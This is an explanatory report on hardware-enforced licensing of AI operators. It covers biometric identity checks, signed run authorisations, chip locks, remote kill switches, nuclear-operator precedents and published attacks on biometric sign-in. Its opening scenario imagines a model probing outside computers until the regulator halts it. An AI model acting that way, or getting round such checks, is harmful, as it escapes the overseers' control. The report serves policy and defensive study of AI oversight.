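# Hardware-Enforced Operator Licensing for AI Systems: Biometric Checks, Signed Authorisations and Remote Shutdown

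## What does it mean to license an AI operator in hardware?

Hardware-enforced operator licensing is a proposed way of controlling who may run powerful AI systems. A person would need a licence to run one, as a pilot needs a licence to fly. The chips that do the computing would enforce this rule: they would not run until a licensed person had proved their identity and signed an authorisation for the job. The parts of such a system exist as designs, prototypes or products in other industries, but nobody appears to have combined them into a working system or published a full specification for one.

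Suppose an engineer at a drug company wants to run a powerful model over a weekend on a rack of AI chips. When she switches on the rack, the chips have power but compute nothing. She looks into a camera, and the system confirms who she is and checks that her licence covers this class of model and has not expired. She then uses a cryptographic key that only she controls to sign a short statement naming the model, the chips and the length of the run. The chips check the signature and start running the model. On Sunday morning, the model begins probing computers outside the company. The regulator stops renewing permission for the run, and the chips halt within minutes.

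The engineer is the operator, the person who starts, directs and answers for the run. She doesn't need to have developed the model or to own the chips, which may belong to her employer or to a cloud company. The run depends on five links, each with its own purpose.

1. The *operator licence* is a legal permission for a person to operate a class of AI system. It keeps out people whom no regulator has approved.
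2. The *identity check* establishes that the person at the controls is the licence holder. Without it, anyone could borrow, buy or steal a licence.
3. The *signed authorisation* ties one run to one person, so that no run goes ahead without somebody to answer for it.
4. The *chip lock* stops the hardware from working without a valid authorisation. It makes stolen or smuggled chips useless, and it prevents a lawful owner from skipping the first three steps.
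5. The *remote shutdown* ends a run that began lawfully and has since become dangerous.

If one of these safeguards is missing, some of the others fail. Without a chip lock, anyone who has the hardware can ignore the licence and the signature. A chip lock without an identity check stops a thief from using stolen chips, but it does not stop an intruder who takes over a session in a licensed data centre. The shutdown reaches only chips that carry the lock, so a copy of the model on ordinary hardware keeps running.

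### Three kinds of licence

Writers on this subject use the word "licence" for three different things. One is an operator licence, which a person holds under the law. *The AI Driver's Licence*, a policy proposal on the forum LessWrong, uses the word in this sense. A regulator would grant the licence to a person who met its conditions and could revoke it for misconduct.

A chip licence applies to a machine. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes it as a small file that allows one particular chip to do a set amount of work. A regulator signs the file so that the chip can reject forgeries. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, warn that this digital licence is unrelated to legal ones, such as a government's approval to export chips. They use "chip operator"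 to mean whoever runs the hardware and must obtain new licences for it. This will usually be a company, not an operator in the sense of the engineer above.

The third sense is an account with an AI company or a cloud provider. Accounts are already a common means of control, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, counts account suspension among the few enforcement tools that work today. An account can also require an identity check. A US executive order of October 2023 called for cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, though a later order revoked it in January 2025. Some shutdown products also work through accounts. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, has an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one AI agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials that agents need, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI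 kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). But an account gives the provider control only over its own machines, so a customer can avoid that control by moving to another provider or using chips on their own premises.

An operator's licence and a chip's licence can lapse independently. An engineer may hold a valid operator licence while the licences on her chips have expired. Or a regulator may revoke her licence while her employer's chips have a month's allowance left, and they will still run for her. Linking the two would require a specific rule, for instance that the issuer sends a chip licence only in response to a request signed by a licensed operator. The main published designs for chip licensing contain no such rule.

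### Terms from computer security

Authentication and authorisation are different. NIST, the US standards agency, defines authentication as "verifying the identity of a user, process, or device", often as a condition of access. Authorisation is the permission itself, which here takes the form of a signed statement that a given action may go ahead. Matching the engineer's face to her record authenticates her but doesn't authorise her to do anything, because her face would still match if her licence had expired. NIST's definition also covers devices, so a system can authenticate a chip very thoroughly without authenticating any person.

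A digital signature is a code computed from a message and a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key, which the signer can publish, can check the code, but nobody can forge it without the private key. If someone alters the message afterwards, for example by changing "two days" to "two years", the check fails. A valid signature shows only that the private key was used. The identity check has to establish whether the engineer used it, or a colleague who found her key card, or a program on her laptop.

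Signatures also give no protection against replay, in which an attacker resends an old, genuine message, as NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity terms points out. Last month's authorisation, for example, still carries a valid signature. The usual remedy is a nonce, a number used once. The chip issues a fresh nonce, the signer includes it in the statement, and the chip accepts only a statement that contains that nonce. It therefore rejects last month's statement, which contains an old one. Petrie's later design, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), uses random nonces for this purpose.

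The next three terms concern the chip itself. Most computer security protects a machine's owner from strangers, but in a licensing scheme, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, the attackers could be the users themselves, who have physical access to the hardware.

Secure boot is a start-up check that a chip loads only software signed by its maker. Without it, an owner could install a version of the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) with the licence check removed. Attestation lets someone check remotely whether this has happened. The chip reports its identity and the software it is running, and signs the report with a private key. A regulator can verify the signature because the manufacturer keeps a record of each chip's public key. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor meant to protect code and data even from the machine's owner. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100,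 a widely used AI chip, has one. These three mechanisms can show that an untampered chip is running approved software, but they don't identify the person operating it, and the software will accept commands from anyone who has access.

Locks also differ in how they fail. An electric door lock can fail open, which means it unlocks when the power goes out, or fail closed. *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a US National Institutes of Health bulletin, describes the second kind as staying locked on the secure side during a power cut. NIST's *fail secure* entry applies the idea to computers, where the system shuts down in a way that preserves its secure state, although the failure may still damage something.

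An AI chip can have two kinds of remote off-switch. A stop signal orders a running machine to halt. If the signal never arrives, the machine carries on, so this design fails open. A dead-man's switch halts the machine unless permission keeps arriving, so it fails closed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for tamper-resistant AI hardware, calls a required, expiring licence the only reliable form of remote off-switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block an order to stop. That argument is convincing where the owner is the adversary, but a network fault or an outage at the regulator would also stop lawful work once the current permission ran out, possibly including work that keeps a hospital or a power grid running.

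### From export controls to chip licences

The idea grew out of US export controls. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, smugglers evaded the restrictions, and the Commerce Department asked for technical ways to enforce them. Three reports in 2024 gave chip-level licensing its present form.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip from operating without an up-to-date "operating license", a key that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. The paper argued that much of the technology already existed. iPhones use on-chip mechanisms to keep out unauthorised applications, and Google uses them to verify remotely that nobody has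 compromised the chips in its data centres. The hard part was protecting against tampering by a well-funded owner with physical access to the chip, which the paper estimated would take leading firms between 18 months and four years to achieve.

Kulp and others at the research organisation RAND developed a similar scheme called "offline licensing". In Ansari's account, a chip whose licence expires drops to 1% of its computing performance. The RAND researchers compared the scheme with Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features when the customer buys a licence. Intel's product shows that a chip can check a licence, but it is weaker evidence that the check would be secure, because Intel's paying customers have far less reason to attack the lock than a smuggler or a hostile state would.

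In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) described licensing individual training runs as well as chips. A chip would carry a renewable certificate, and a risky training run could begin only after several parties had signed for it. They based the multi-party scheme on the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that requires more than one authorised person to open. They called enforcement of this sort "highly speculative". Two years later, Ansari still found no prototype of the multi-party scheme and judged that chip off-switches needed further research and development.

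Interest has continued all the same. In December 2024 a follow-up from CNAS (2024) urged the US government to fund the research and exempt chips with suitable security features from new export restrictions. In September 2026 Axios presented the original CNAS proposal as the "ultimate kill switch". Congress has its own AI Kill Switch Act, which the Washington Examiner criticised in *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*.

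### The person at the controls

The physicist Anthony Aguirre compares this kind of licensing to phone security in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. Most modern phones contain hardware that accepts only approved system software, keeps the owner's biometric data on the device and can make a lost or stolen phone useless to anyone else. Aguirre argues that similar hardware in AI chips would let a "governor" license a model to run in small increments and turn it off by withholding permission for the next increment.

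The phone comparison fits the locking mechanism better than the identity check. A phone stores a record of its owner's face or fingerprint and unlocks when a new scan matches it. The chip in Petrie's firmware design stores a regulator's public key and a device number, but no information about any person. Chip owners apply for licences by sending in their device numbers, by email if need be, and the application form "could optionally" ask about the owner, the purpose and the location. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the licence for a large training run goes to a developer that has passed an audit. In the scheme of Sastry and colleagues, the signers might be regulators, independent auditors or an international body. They would judge the run from outside and need not know who is at the keyboard.

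These designs license chips and the organisations that own or use them, but mostly do not specify which person is in charge. This is probably because they came from export control, which is about which companies and countries possess the hardware. Licensing each company is enough for that purpose, but it does not protect against an unqualified employee, a disgruntled one or an outsider with a stolen password, all of whom would be using properly licensed chips.

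The closest thing to a design for the missing link comes from biometrics research. Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar (2026), in *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority*, observe that hardly anyone has explored biometrics as a means of human control over AI agents. Their method combines a fresh scan of the user's face with the agent's identity and the limits of its task to produce a token that the agent carries. An identity service can recover the agent's details from the token only if the scan is close enough to the user's enrolled face. The agent then receives ordinary software credentials for the task. No chip checks the token, and the agent's hardware would run without it.

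## Who would need a licence, and what would it certify?

A law requiring operator licences would have to define "operator". An engineer with her own rack of chips is an easy case, because she alone starts the run, directs it and can stop it. Most uses of AI divide these roles. When a customer uses a bank's chatbot, the customer chooses the question, the bank's staff decide which accounts and tools the chatbot can reach, and an AI company runs the model in a data centre.

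Lawmakers could license every user of an advanced system, as they license drivers, or only the staff who run large deployments, as the United States does with nuclear reactor operators. Or they could license the company and let it choose its own staff, which would require far fewer licences than licensing every user. They could also license the machine itself. *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues, 2026) suggests that familiar routines such as driving exams may build more trust in autonomous systems than technical checklists do. Lawmakers would still need a rule about who may run a model that passed such an exam.

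### A driver's licence for AI users

*The AI Driver's Licence* proposes licensing every user of "advanced" AI systems. Applicants would study how to use these systems safely and ethically, pass an online exam and show valid identification. The companies that offer them would have to check that their customers held a licence. An international standards body such as ISO would define the requirements. Independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would audit both the issuers and the AI companies and penalise those that broke the rules.

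To keep the licence cheap and quick to get, the proposal rejects background checks for now, although it cites a correlation between US background checks on gun buyers and a 15% drop in the homicide rate. This is a strange choice for a scheme whose main targets include malicious use. A short course may make careless users more careful, but malicious users can still pass the exam. Against them, the main benefit would be a register of licence holders, which could help investigators after the harm had occurred.

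The scope is also a problem. The proposal is meant to cover systems that could seriously threaten society, which it identifies by the "high-risk" category in the EU's AI Act. But that category depends largely on what people use a system for, such as hiring, medical care or policing, and much less on how capable the system is. A clerk who sorts job applications with a simple program might need a licence, while someone who uses a far more powerful general model to look for security holes might not. The proposal itself calls for a review of whether the category is suitable.

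One commenter on the proposal predicted that the licence would require applicants to follow whatever rules a committee and its pressure groups had written, rather than test their expertise, and would mostly serve to hold back business competitors. The commenter also objected that an international body would give China and Russia a vote on what software people elsewhere may have. The worry about expertise is hard to dismiss because the proposal contains no syllabus, and it is not obvious what five hours of teaching could cover that would make someone safe with a general-purpose system.

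### Licensing developers instead

The best-known American proposals would license developers. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a bipartisan framework that included a licensing regime for advanced models. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes how such a regime might work, using Microsoft and OpenAI as an example. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need separate licences to train a model there and to release it. To qualify, the companies would have to protect the model from theft, test it for dangerous abilities and monitor it after release.

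Developer licences would cover some dangers that operator licences cannot, such as a foreign government stealing a model during training, before it has any users. But once a model is on sale, a developer licence does not show who is using it or whether they know what they are doing.

According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the US government already licenses AI developers in practice. An executive order of 2 June 2026 stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off public sale at the time. OpenAI then restricted the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration approved a broad launch. The Center is a critic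 of the administration, and "licensing" is its own description. Still, these events show that officials can control a model's release without a licensing law, at least when only a few companies make such models, though they could not control millions of users this way.

### How the United States licenses reactor operators

The closest precedent for licensing individual staff comes from nuclear power. *Operators' Licenses* (1987), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a person who works the controls of a US reactor to hold a personal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). "Controls" are the mechanisms that directly affect the reactor's power level or its reactivity, which is how readily the chain reaction grows. A senior operator's licence also lets its holder direct other operators. Trainees may work the controls without a licence if a licensed operator is present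 and directing them.

This licence demands much more than the proposed one for AI users:

| | AI driver's licence (proposed) | US reactor operator's licence |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 5 to 12 hours of study | Training by the employer, including at least five significant changes to reactivity or power, on the reactor or a simulator |
| Test | Online exam | Written exam and a practical operating test |
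| Health | No requirement | Medical examination every two years |
| Scope | All advanced AI systems | Specified controls at a specified plant |
| Expiry | None, unless new models call for new training | After six years, or when the holder leaves the employer |

The written exam draws on 14 subjects, from the physics of fission to emergency procedures. In the operating test, candidates interpret alarms, run the systems that remove heat from the reactor and work as part of a control-room team. Someone who fails must wait two months before applying again, six months after a second failure and two years after each further failure.

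To stay in practice, licence holders must also work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they return to normal duty. Licence holders take an operating test every year and retrain regularly. They must also take part in drug and alcohol testing and report any felony conviction within 30 days.

Separate rules require a senior operator to be in the control room and another licensed person to be at the controls while a conventional reactor is running. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set minimum staffing levels in 1983, after the accident at the Three Mile Island power station, according to its *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*.

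Nuclear plants have broken this rule by accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995) describes seven lapses between 1992 and 1994. At the Hope Creek plant, two supervisors left the control room by different doors, each believing the other was staying. At Byron Station, the only senior operator in the room left to investigate an equipment problem while one of the two reactors was at full power. The room had no senior operator for about 22 minutes, and the remaining staff noticed only when a colleague called asking for one. Some plants responded by putting clips or bands on security cards to remind operators not to leave.

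The supervisors at Hope Creek and Byron had all passed exams showing that they could do the job, but their licences could not ensure that they were in the room. The operator of an AI system could be absent for much longer. If an engineer signs an authorisation on Friday evening and goes home, it stays valid all weekend, even if nobody is watching the model. A licensing scheme would therefore need a staffing rule as well as an exam, and some way to check during the run that the operator is still there.

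### From one control room to thousands of copies

The most useful idea to borrow from the reactor rules is that people need a licence to work the controls, but not to use the electricity. For an AI system, the controls might include starting a run, choosing which tools and accounts the model can reach, turning off its safeguards and shutting it down. Under this definition, the engineer and some of the bank's staff would need a licence, but the bank's customer would not. The rule that a licence ends with the job would also transfer easily. It would shut out a disgruntled former employee, provided the employer reported the departure promptly.

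The exam would be harder to copy. A reactor operator learns one plant, and a simulator used for the required practice must reproduce the plant's most recent load of fuel. But an AI company can replace its model several times a year. Smith notes that even leading developers discover safety problems and new abilities after releasing a model, so an examiner could not test how a candidate would handle them. A realistic exam might have to focus on general skills, such as limiting a model's access, reading its activity logs and knowing when to stop it.

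Staffing levels are another difficulty. A reactor has one control room, but a company can run thousands of copies of the same model, each doing a different task. If a company runs 100,000 copies around the clock and assigns one operator to every 100, it needs 1,000 operators on duty at any moment. Covering all 168 hours of the week would take about 4,200 employees working 40 hours each. If one operator could oversee all the copies, five employees would be enough, but none of them could follow what the copies were doing. A regulator would have to set a limit between these extremes without guidance from the reactor rules.

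Another possible model is the lighter regime that the NRC's newest rules create for some new reactors. The rules took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the American Action Forum. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* reserves this regime for plants that can handle accidents without human action, using safety features that no credible human mistake could disable. Staff at these plants do not apply for individual licences. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally licensed reactor operators*, a general licence covers anyone whose job may involve working the controls, though the NRC can suspend it for a particular person. The employer must still train and examine its operators and report their identities to the NRC every year. Someone must also monitor the reactor continuously and be able to shut it down immediately.

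The NRC therefore sets stricter personal requirements where safety depends more on what the operator does. An advanced AI system fits neither regime well. Thousands of copies can act faster than an operator can review their work, so relying on the operator's skill is risky. But the lighter regime requires evidence that the system would remain safe without human action, which no developer can yet provide. A dependable chip lock would help because it could halt the computing even if the operator did nothing, but someone would still have to notice the model misbehaving before permission for the run was renewed.

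### Human overseers in EU law

Under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system must assign oversight of that system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the support they need. The organisation decides who is competent, and the Act does not require these people to hold a licence, take a state exam or join a public register.

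Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if applying it would be disproportionate. The two people approve the use of a result after the system has produced it, whereas the signers in a hardware licensing scheme would have to approve the run itself.

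Under the Act as passed, both duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and biometric identification.

Chinese rules go further by requiring ordinary users to register under their real names to access AI systems, according to *The AI Driver's Licence*, which argues that a licence check would be a small addition. The check itself may be, but somebody would still have to teach and examine all those users.

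### Identity checks at AI companies

OpenAI already requires proof of identity before it relaxes some of its models' safeguards. Its Daybreak programme is for security professionals, who often need help with tasks that a model would normally refuse because criminals ask for the same things. Of the programme's two levels, Blue and Red, Red gives access to more specialised models. Both levels resemble an operator licence in some ways, although a private company issues the permission and can change the terms.

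An individual applicant must be at least 18, have a paid account and verify their identity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the identity check includes government identification. Applicants also need a physical security key, a small device that holds a secret nobody can copy to another machine. OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to meet the account-security requirements. A user who removes the key can lose approval and have to verify their identity again.

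OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Approval therefore means that a known person has given an acceptable reason for access. It is only indirect evidence of skill, because the programme has no exam. OpenAI does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse, and it keeps other safeguards active for approved users.

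Organisations follow a separate route. Once OpenAI has approved a company, its account owner can turn on Daybreak for a software project. Programs then get access with the project's key, a string of characters that works for any program or person that has it. This is practical for a company that runs automated security tests all night, but it doesn't link access to an individual as the physical key does. An operator licensing scheme would face the same trade-off whenever software, rather than a person, starts a job.

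OpenAI found a technical fault in the programme's verification process, removed access from the affected individual users and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff cannot override a verification decision. These users could still use ChatGPT with its standard safeguards, so the damage was limited. If a similar fault cancelled operator licences in a scheme with locked chips, lawful work would stop altogether. A public licensing body would need a quick way to correct its mistakes and an appeal process that could overrule the automated check.

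### Incumbents, paperwork and numbers

Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), by a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), argues that licensing protects established companies. The FCC, which oversees more than three million radio-frequency licences, originally expected broadcasters to serve the public in return for theirs by airing diverse voices and providing fair coverage. Over time the industry persuaded regulators to weaken or drop many of those conditions, and the licences came to protect the businesses that held them.

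This is a stronger argument against developer licences than against operator licences. A regulator can grant an operator licence to everybody who passes the exam, whereas giving a radio frequency to one broadcaster excludes others. But established companies could still benefit. A large company can pay for training and employ enough licensed staff to cover every shift, while a start-up with six employees may not be able to. Large companies might also shape the exam. US nuclear plants, for instance, are allowed to write and grade their own operators' written exams, although the NRC must approve the questions.

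The criticism that a licence would certify only paperwork is more damaging to the driver's licence proposal. The proposal predicts that if independent organisations issue the licences, the cheapest and most convenient ones will be the most successful, and it treats this as a way to speed up adoption. But this competition would also reward issuers for making their exams easy. Applicants could cheat in online exams by having an AI model answer the questions, and Smith wrote in January 2024 that trained models could already pass the bar exam. A supervised practical test would be much harder to cheat in, but it would need examiners, equipment and time.

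The time needed for training and testing limits how many people a demanding scheme could cover. If ten million people needed the AI driver's licence, even the minimum course would take them 50 million hours in total. An online course could handle that number, but practical tests like those for reactor operators could not. So a regulator could give a superficial licence to nearly everyone or a demanding one to a small group. The demanding licence seems the better choice for people who control large deployments or want a model's safeguards removed. Ordinary users would then need only the checks that AI companies already make on their accounts.

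That would leave out people who download an open model (one published for anyone to run) and use it on their own machines. The Brookings article compares them to pirate radio stations, one of which the FCC traced to a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Unlicensed AI would be harder to find, because inspectors can follow a pirate station's signal, but a model on a private computer need not transmit anything. An exam or an account check cannot stop an unlicensed person from running such a model, and a chip lock could do so only if the model needed chips that had one.

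## How would the machine know who the operator is?

An operator licence keeps out unqualified people only if the system can tell the licence holder from everyone else. Anyone who learns a password or picks up a security key can use it. Biometrics, the automated recognition of people by their bodies or behaviour, ties the check more closely to one person. Most systems use the face, a fingerprint or the iris, though software can also recognise a voice, a way of walking or a typing rhythm.

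### How a biometric check works

The process begins with enrolment, which links a person's physical features to their name. Suppose the engineer takes her passport to the licensing authority. An official or a program checks that the passport is genuine and that her face matches the photograph in it. A camera then records her face, and software reduces the image to a template, a set of numbers describing her facial features. The system stores the template with her licence number.

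When she wants to start a run, a camera takes a new image, called the live sample. The software turns this into numbers in the same way and calculates how similar they are to the template. If the similarity score is above a fixed threshold, the system accepts her.

The system needs a threshold because no two images of a face are identical. Lighting, glasses and the angle of the head all change the numbers, so two images of the same person match only approximately, whereas a password is either right or wrong. The false match rate is the share of comparisons in which the system accepts the wrong person, and the false non-match rate is the share in which it rejects the right one. Raising the threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second, so the designer has to choose between letting in more strangers and turning away the engineer more often.

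A mistake at enrolment does more damage than a later one. If an impostor enrols in the engineer's name with a forged passport, the system will reliably recognise the impostor as the engineer for years. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for US government online services, let automated document checks pass as many as one forgery in ten. Among other safeguards, they also require the identity service to compare the applicant's details with reliable records and to notify the applicant at a confirmed address, so that a victim of impersonation can object. A body that licensed AI operators could enrol candidates in person when they arrived for a practical exam, which would also make it harder for a candidate to have a better-qualified friend take it.

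### Matching on a device or in a central register

The comparison can take place on a device the operator carries, which holds both her template and a private key. Passkeys, a replacement for passwords, commonly work like this on phones and laptops. When she registers, her device creates a pair of keys and sends the public one to the licensing body. Each time she signs in, the licensing body sends a nonce. The device compares her face or fingerprint with the template, and a match unlocks the private key, which signs the nonce. The licensing body checks the signature without receiving her biometric data. The same key could sign the authorisation for a run.

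Many passkey systems copy the private key to the user's other devices through a cloud account, so she can still log in if she loses her phone. NIST forbids this at the highest of its three levels of assurance, where the key must stay in protected hardware. An operator licence would probably need the same rule, because each copy could be stolen or lent.

The alternative is a central register, where a server holds the templates of all operators and receives the live sample over a network. If the engineer gives her licence number, the server can compare the sample with her record alone. Without the number, it has to search the whole register for her face.

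If biometrics are matched locally, on the operator's own device, an attacker has to obtain that particular device and fool its sensor, and breaking into one device exposes only one operator. But the licensing body learns only that the device recognised somebody. Many phones let their owner enrol several fingers, and one could be a colleague's. With a central register, the operator can't choose whose fingerprints are enrolled. The licensing body can also use the register to detect someone who has lost a licence for misconduct and applies for another under a false name. But a break-in could expose every operator at once, and a network fault could lock them all out. NIST recommends local comparison because central servers offer more scope for large-scale attacks. A service that matches centrally must authenticate the camera, or the device containing it, before taking a sample.

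A licensing scheme could use both a central register and biometric templates stored on individual devices. When an operator enrols, the licensing body could search the register once for duplicates, then issue a device that holds only the template recorded that day. Daily checks would take place on the device. The licensing body would still have to protect the register, but could keep it disconnected from the systems that start AI runs.

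### What the error rates mean

The US guidelines set different limits for enrolment and for later sign-ins:

| | Enrolment | Each later sign-in |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate, one-to-one | 1 in 10,000 or lower | 1 in 10,000 or lower for every demographic group |
| False non-match rate | 1 in 100 or lower | Below 5% (recommended) |
| Searches of a register | At most 1 false result per 1,000 searches | No limit set |
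| Impostors' fakes accepted | Below 7% for remote checks | Below 7% (recommended) |

NIST used to accept one false match in 1,000. The stricter figure reflects better technology and brings the guidelines closer to other standards, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. One of those standards comes from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes passkeys. A laboratory can test for a rate this low with a modest number of people. The revision history of the FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) records a minimum of 245 test subjects in a 2017 draft. Comparing every subject with every other gives about 30,000 pairs, and a system at the limit would wrongly match about three of them. Testing for one false match in a million this way would take about ten times as many people.

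The protection given by a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 depends on how many comparisons the system makes. If a random stranger claims to be the engineer, the system makes one comparison, and he has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting in. If the system instead searches a register of a million operators for his face, it makes a million comparisons and returns about 100 wrong matches. A scheme that admitted anyone matched by such a search would let in practically every stranger, each under some licensed operator's name.

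A register of that size would need a false match rate of about one in a billion per comparison to meet NIST's limit of one false result per 1,000 searches. That rate is 100,000 times stricter than the one-to-one requirement. Even then, a person must review any match before the service refuses enrolment, because the two faces may belong to twins.

The other error is rejecting the rightful operator. If the engineer signs in eight times a day for 250 working days, a system with a false non-match rate of 3% will reject her about 60 times in those 2,000 checks. At NIST's recommended ceiling of 5%, the number rises to 100. A second attempt usually works. She would fail twice in a row only about twice a year if the errors were independent, but they often share a cause, such as a cut finger that fails all day. Rejection is a nuisance when she wants to start a run, but dangerous when she urgently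 needs to stop one. The scheme should therefore require the check for starting or extending a run, but not for halting it.

These rates do not measure how well a system resists deliberate fraud. The tests behind the false match rate use "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own faces or fingers without trying to imitate anyone. A fraudster would present a copy of the engineer's face, such as a mask. A system that almost never confuses two strangers may still accept a good mask, because the mask reproduces the features the system measures.

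NIST sets a separate limit for this kind of fraud. Fakes may succeed up to 7% of the time, which is 700 times the limit for random strangers. NIST also permits up to ten failed attempts in a row before the system must impose a delay, provided the system can detect fakes. If each attempt with a fake had an independent 7% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a sensor that has rejected a mask once will probably reject it again, but the calculation shows why a biometric is a weak safeguard by itself.

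NIST points out that biometric characteristics are not secrets. Anyone can photograph a face, and people leave fingerprints on the objects they touch. NIST therefore requires a service to pair every biometric with a physical authenticator, such as a security key or a phone containing a private key. An impostor then needs the operator's device as well as a copy of her face, and the operator can report a missing device and have it cancelled.

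### Masks, false fingers and false video

In a presentation attack, someone holds a mask or a false finger up to a sensor. The most detailed recent evidence concerns Windows Hello for Business, Microsoft's system for signing in to company computers with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. The security firm ERNW analysed the system for the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency. ERNW's *Windows Hello for Business Full Report Has Been Released* (2026) announced the 170-page report.

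The researchers enrolled a facial mask and then signed in with it, according to SC Media's *German government report details Windows Hello for Business biometric security limitations* (2026). They did not have to imitate a real user, so the test shows little about how easily a thief could copy the engineer's face. An enrolled mask would still be a serious problem for operator licensing, because several people could share one licence by taking turns wearing it. After the researchers enrolled someone in poor conditions, with accessories such as a scarf and glasses, the system accepted a different person. Supervised enrolment would prevent both faults. The researchers tested a 2021 edition of Windows 10, so newer versions may perform differently.

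Older attacks were simpler. ERNW's *Windows Hello for Business Past and Present Attacks* (2025) reports that in 2017 researchers at the security firm SySS signed in to Windows Hello with a paper printout of a face. Microsoft later added a stronger check for fakes. SRLabs' *Spoofing fingerprints*, from the time of the iPhone 5s, describes unlocking a laptop and two phones with a false finger made from a photograph taken with an ordinary phone.

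An injection attack bypasses the camera by inserting false images between it and the software that makes the comparison, so even a perfect mask detector at the lens would miss the attack. ERNW notes that researchers demonstrated this on Windows Hello in 2021 with a USB device that imitated a camera. Microsoft responded with a setting that lets administrators restrict external cameras.

AI has made false images easier to produce. The NIST guidelines warn that attackers increasingly combine injection with AI-generated faces and documents, and that every type of remote identity check is vulnerable in some way. Services must look for virtual cameras and for signs of forgery in the images. In a live video interview, staff must also make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to pass an object between the camera and their face. A fake prepared in advance would fail this test, but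 software that alters live video may get better at passing it.

NIST's guidelines rule out voice comparison. They treat AI as a tool for carrying out familiar kinds of impersonation or increasing their scale, rather than as a separate kind of threat. This is a sensible basis for designing a defence, because if the camera signs its images with a key held in its own hardware, the system can reject substituted video whether a person or a model made it. A signed image can still show a mask, so the system would also need a way to detect masks.

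The Kantara Initiative, which independently certifies identity services against the US guidelines, has added detection of injection attacks to its criteria, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. A licensing law could require such certification, though a certificate would cover only the attacks that assessors knew about when they ran the tests.

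### Attacks behind the sensor

A sensor can work perfectly and still fail to protect the computer. Dark Reading's *Researchers Undermine 'Windows Hello' on Lenovo, Dell, Surface Pro PCs* describes how Blackwing Intelligence, with Microsoft's support, tested the fingerprint readers in three laptops from Dell, Lenovo and Microsoft in 2023 and defeated all three. The readers recognised fingerprints well, and each compared them on its own chip, so the fingerprint data never reached the rest of the computer. The researchers attacked the connection that carried the result from the reader to the laptop.

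Microsoft had developed a protocol to protect this connection, but two of the three readers had it switched off by default and the third had an imperfect version. The attacks required physical access to a laptop whose owner already used fingerprint sign-in. Blackwing's chief executive said the sensor makers had since patched their chips, although Dark Reading could not confirm it. Three laptops are a small sample, but their sensors came from three different manufacturers, so the weakness was not limited to one company.

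An AI chip that relied on a separate camera or fingerprint reader would need a way to confirm that an approval came from a genuine reader and belonged to the current request. A passkey device solves much of this problem by signing a fresh nonce with a private key that a false reader would not have.

Attackers can also change the stored template. At the Black Hat security conference in 2025, two ERNW researchers put one man's face template on a colleague's computer, which then accepted him as the colleague. TechSpot's *New Faceplant attack exposes serious flaw in Windows Hello* quotes Microsoft's reply that such an attacker must already have administrative access. That is reassuring for a company worried about outsiders, but much less so for a licensing scheme, where the attacker may be the owner, who already has that access.

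Microsoft's Enhanced Sign-in Security blocks the attack by isolating the biometric data from the rest of Windows. But not all PCs support it, as Biometric Update's *Security researchers find biometrics vulnerability in Windows Hello for Business* reports, and some without Intel chips may lack the secure camera it needs. A regulator could refuse to recognise sign-ins from unprotected machines, but it would need attestation to enforce the rule, since an owner could falsely claim that the protection was on.

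### The PIN behind the face

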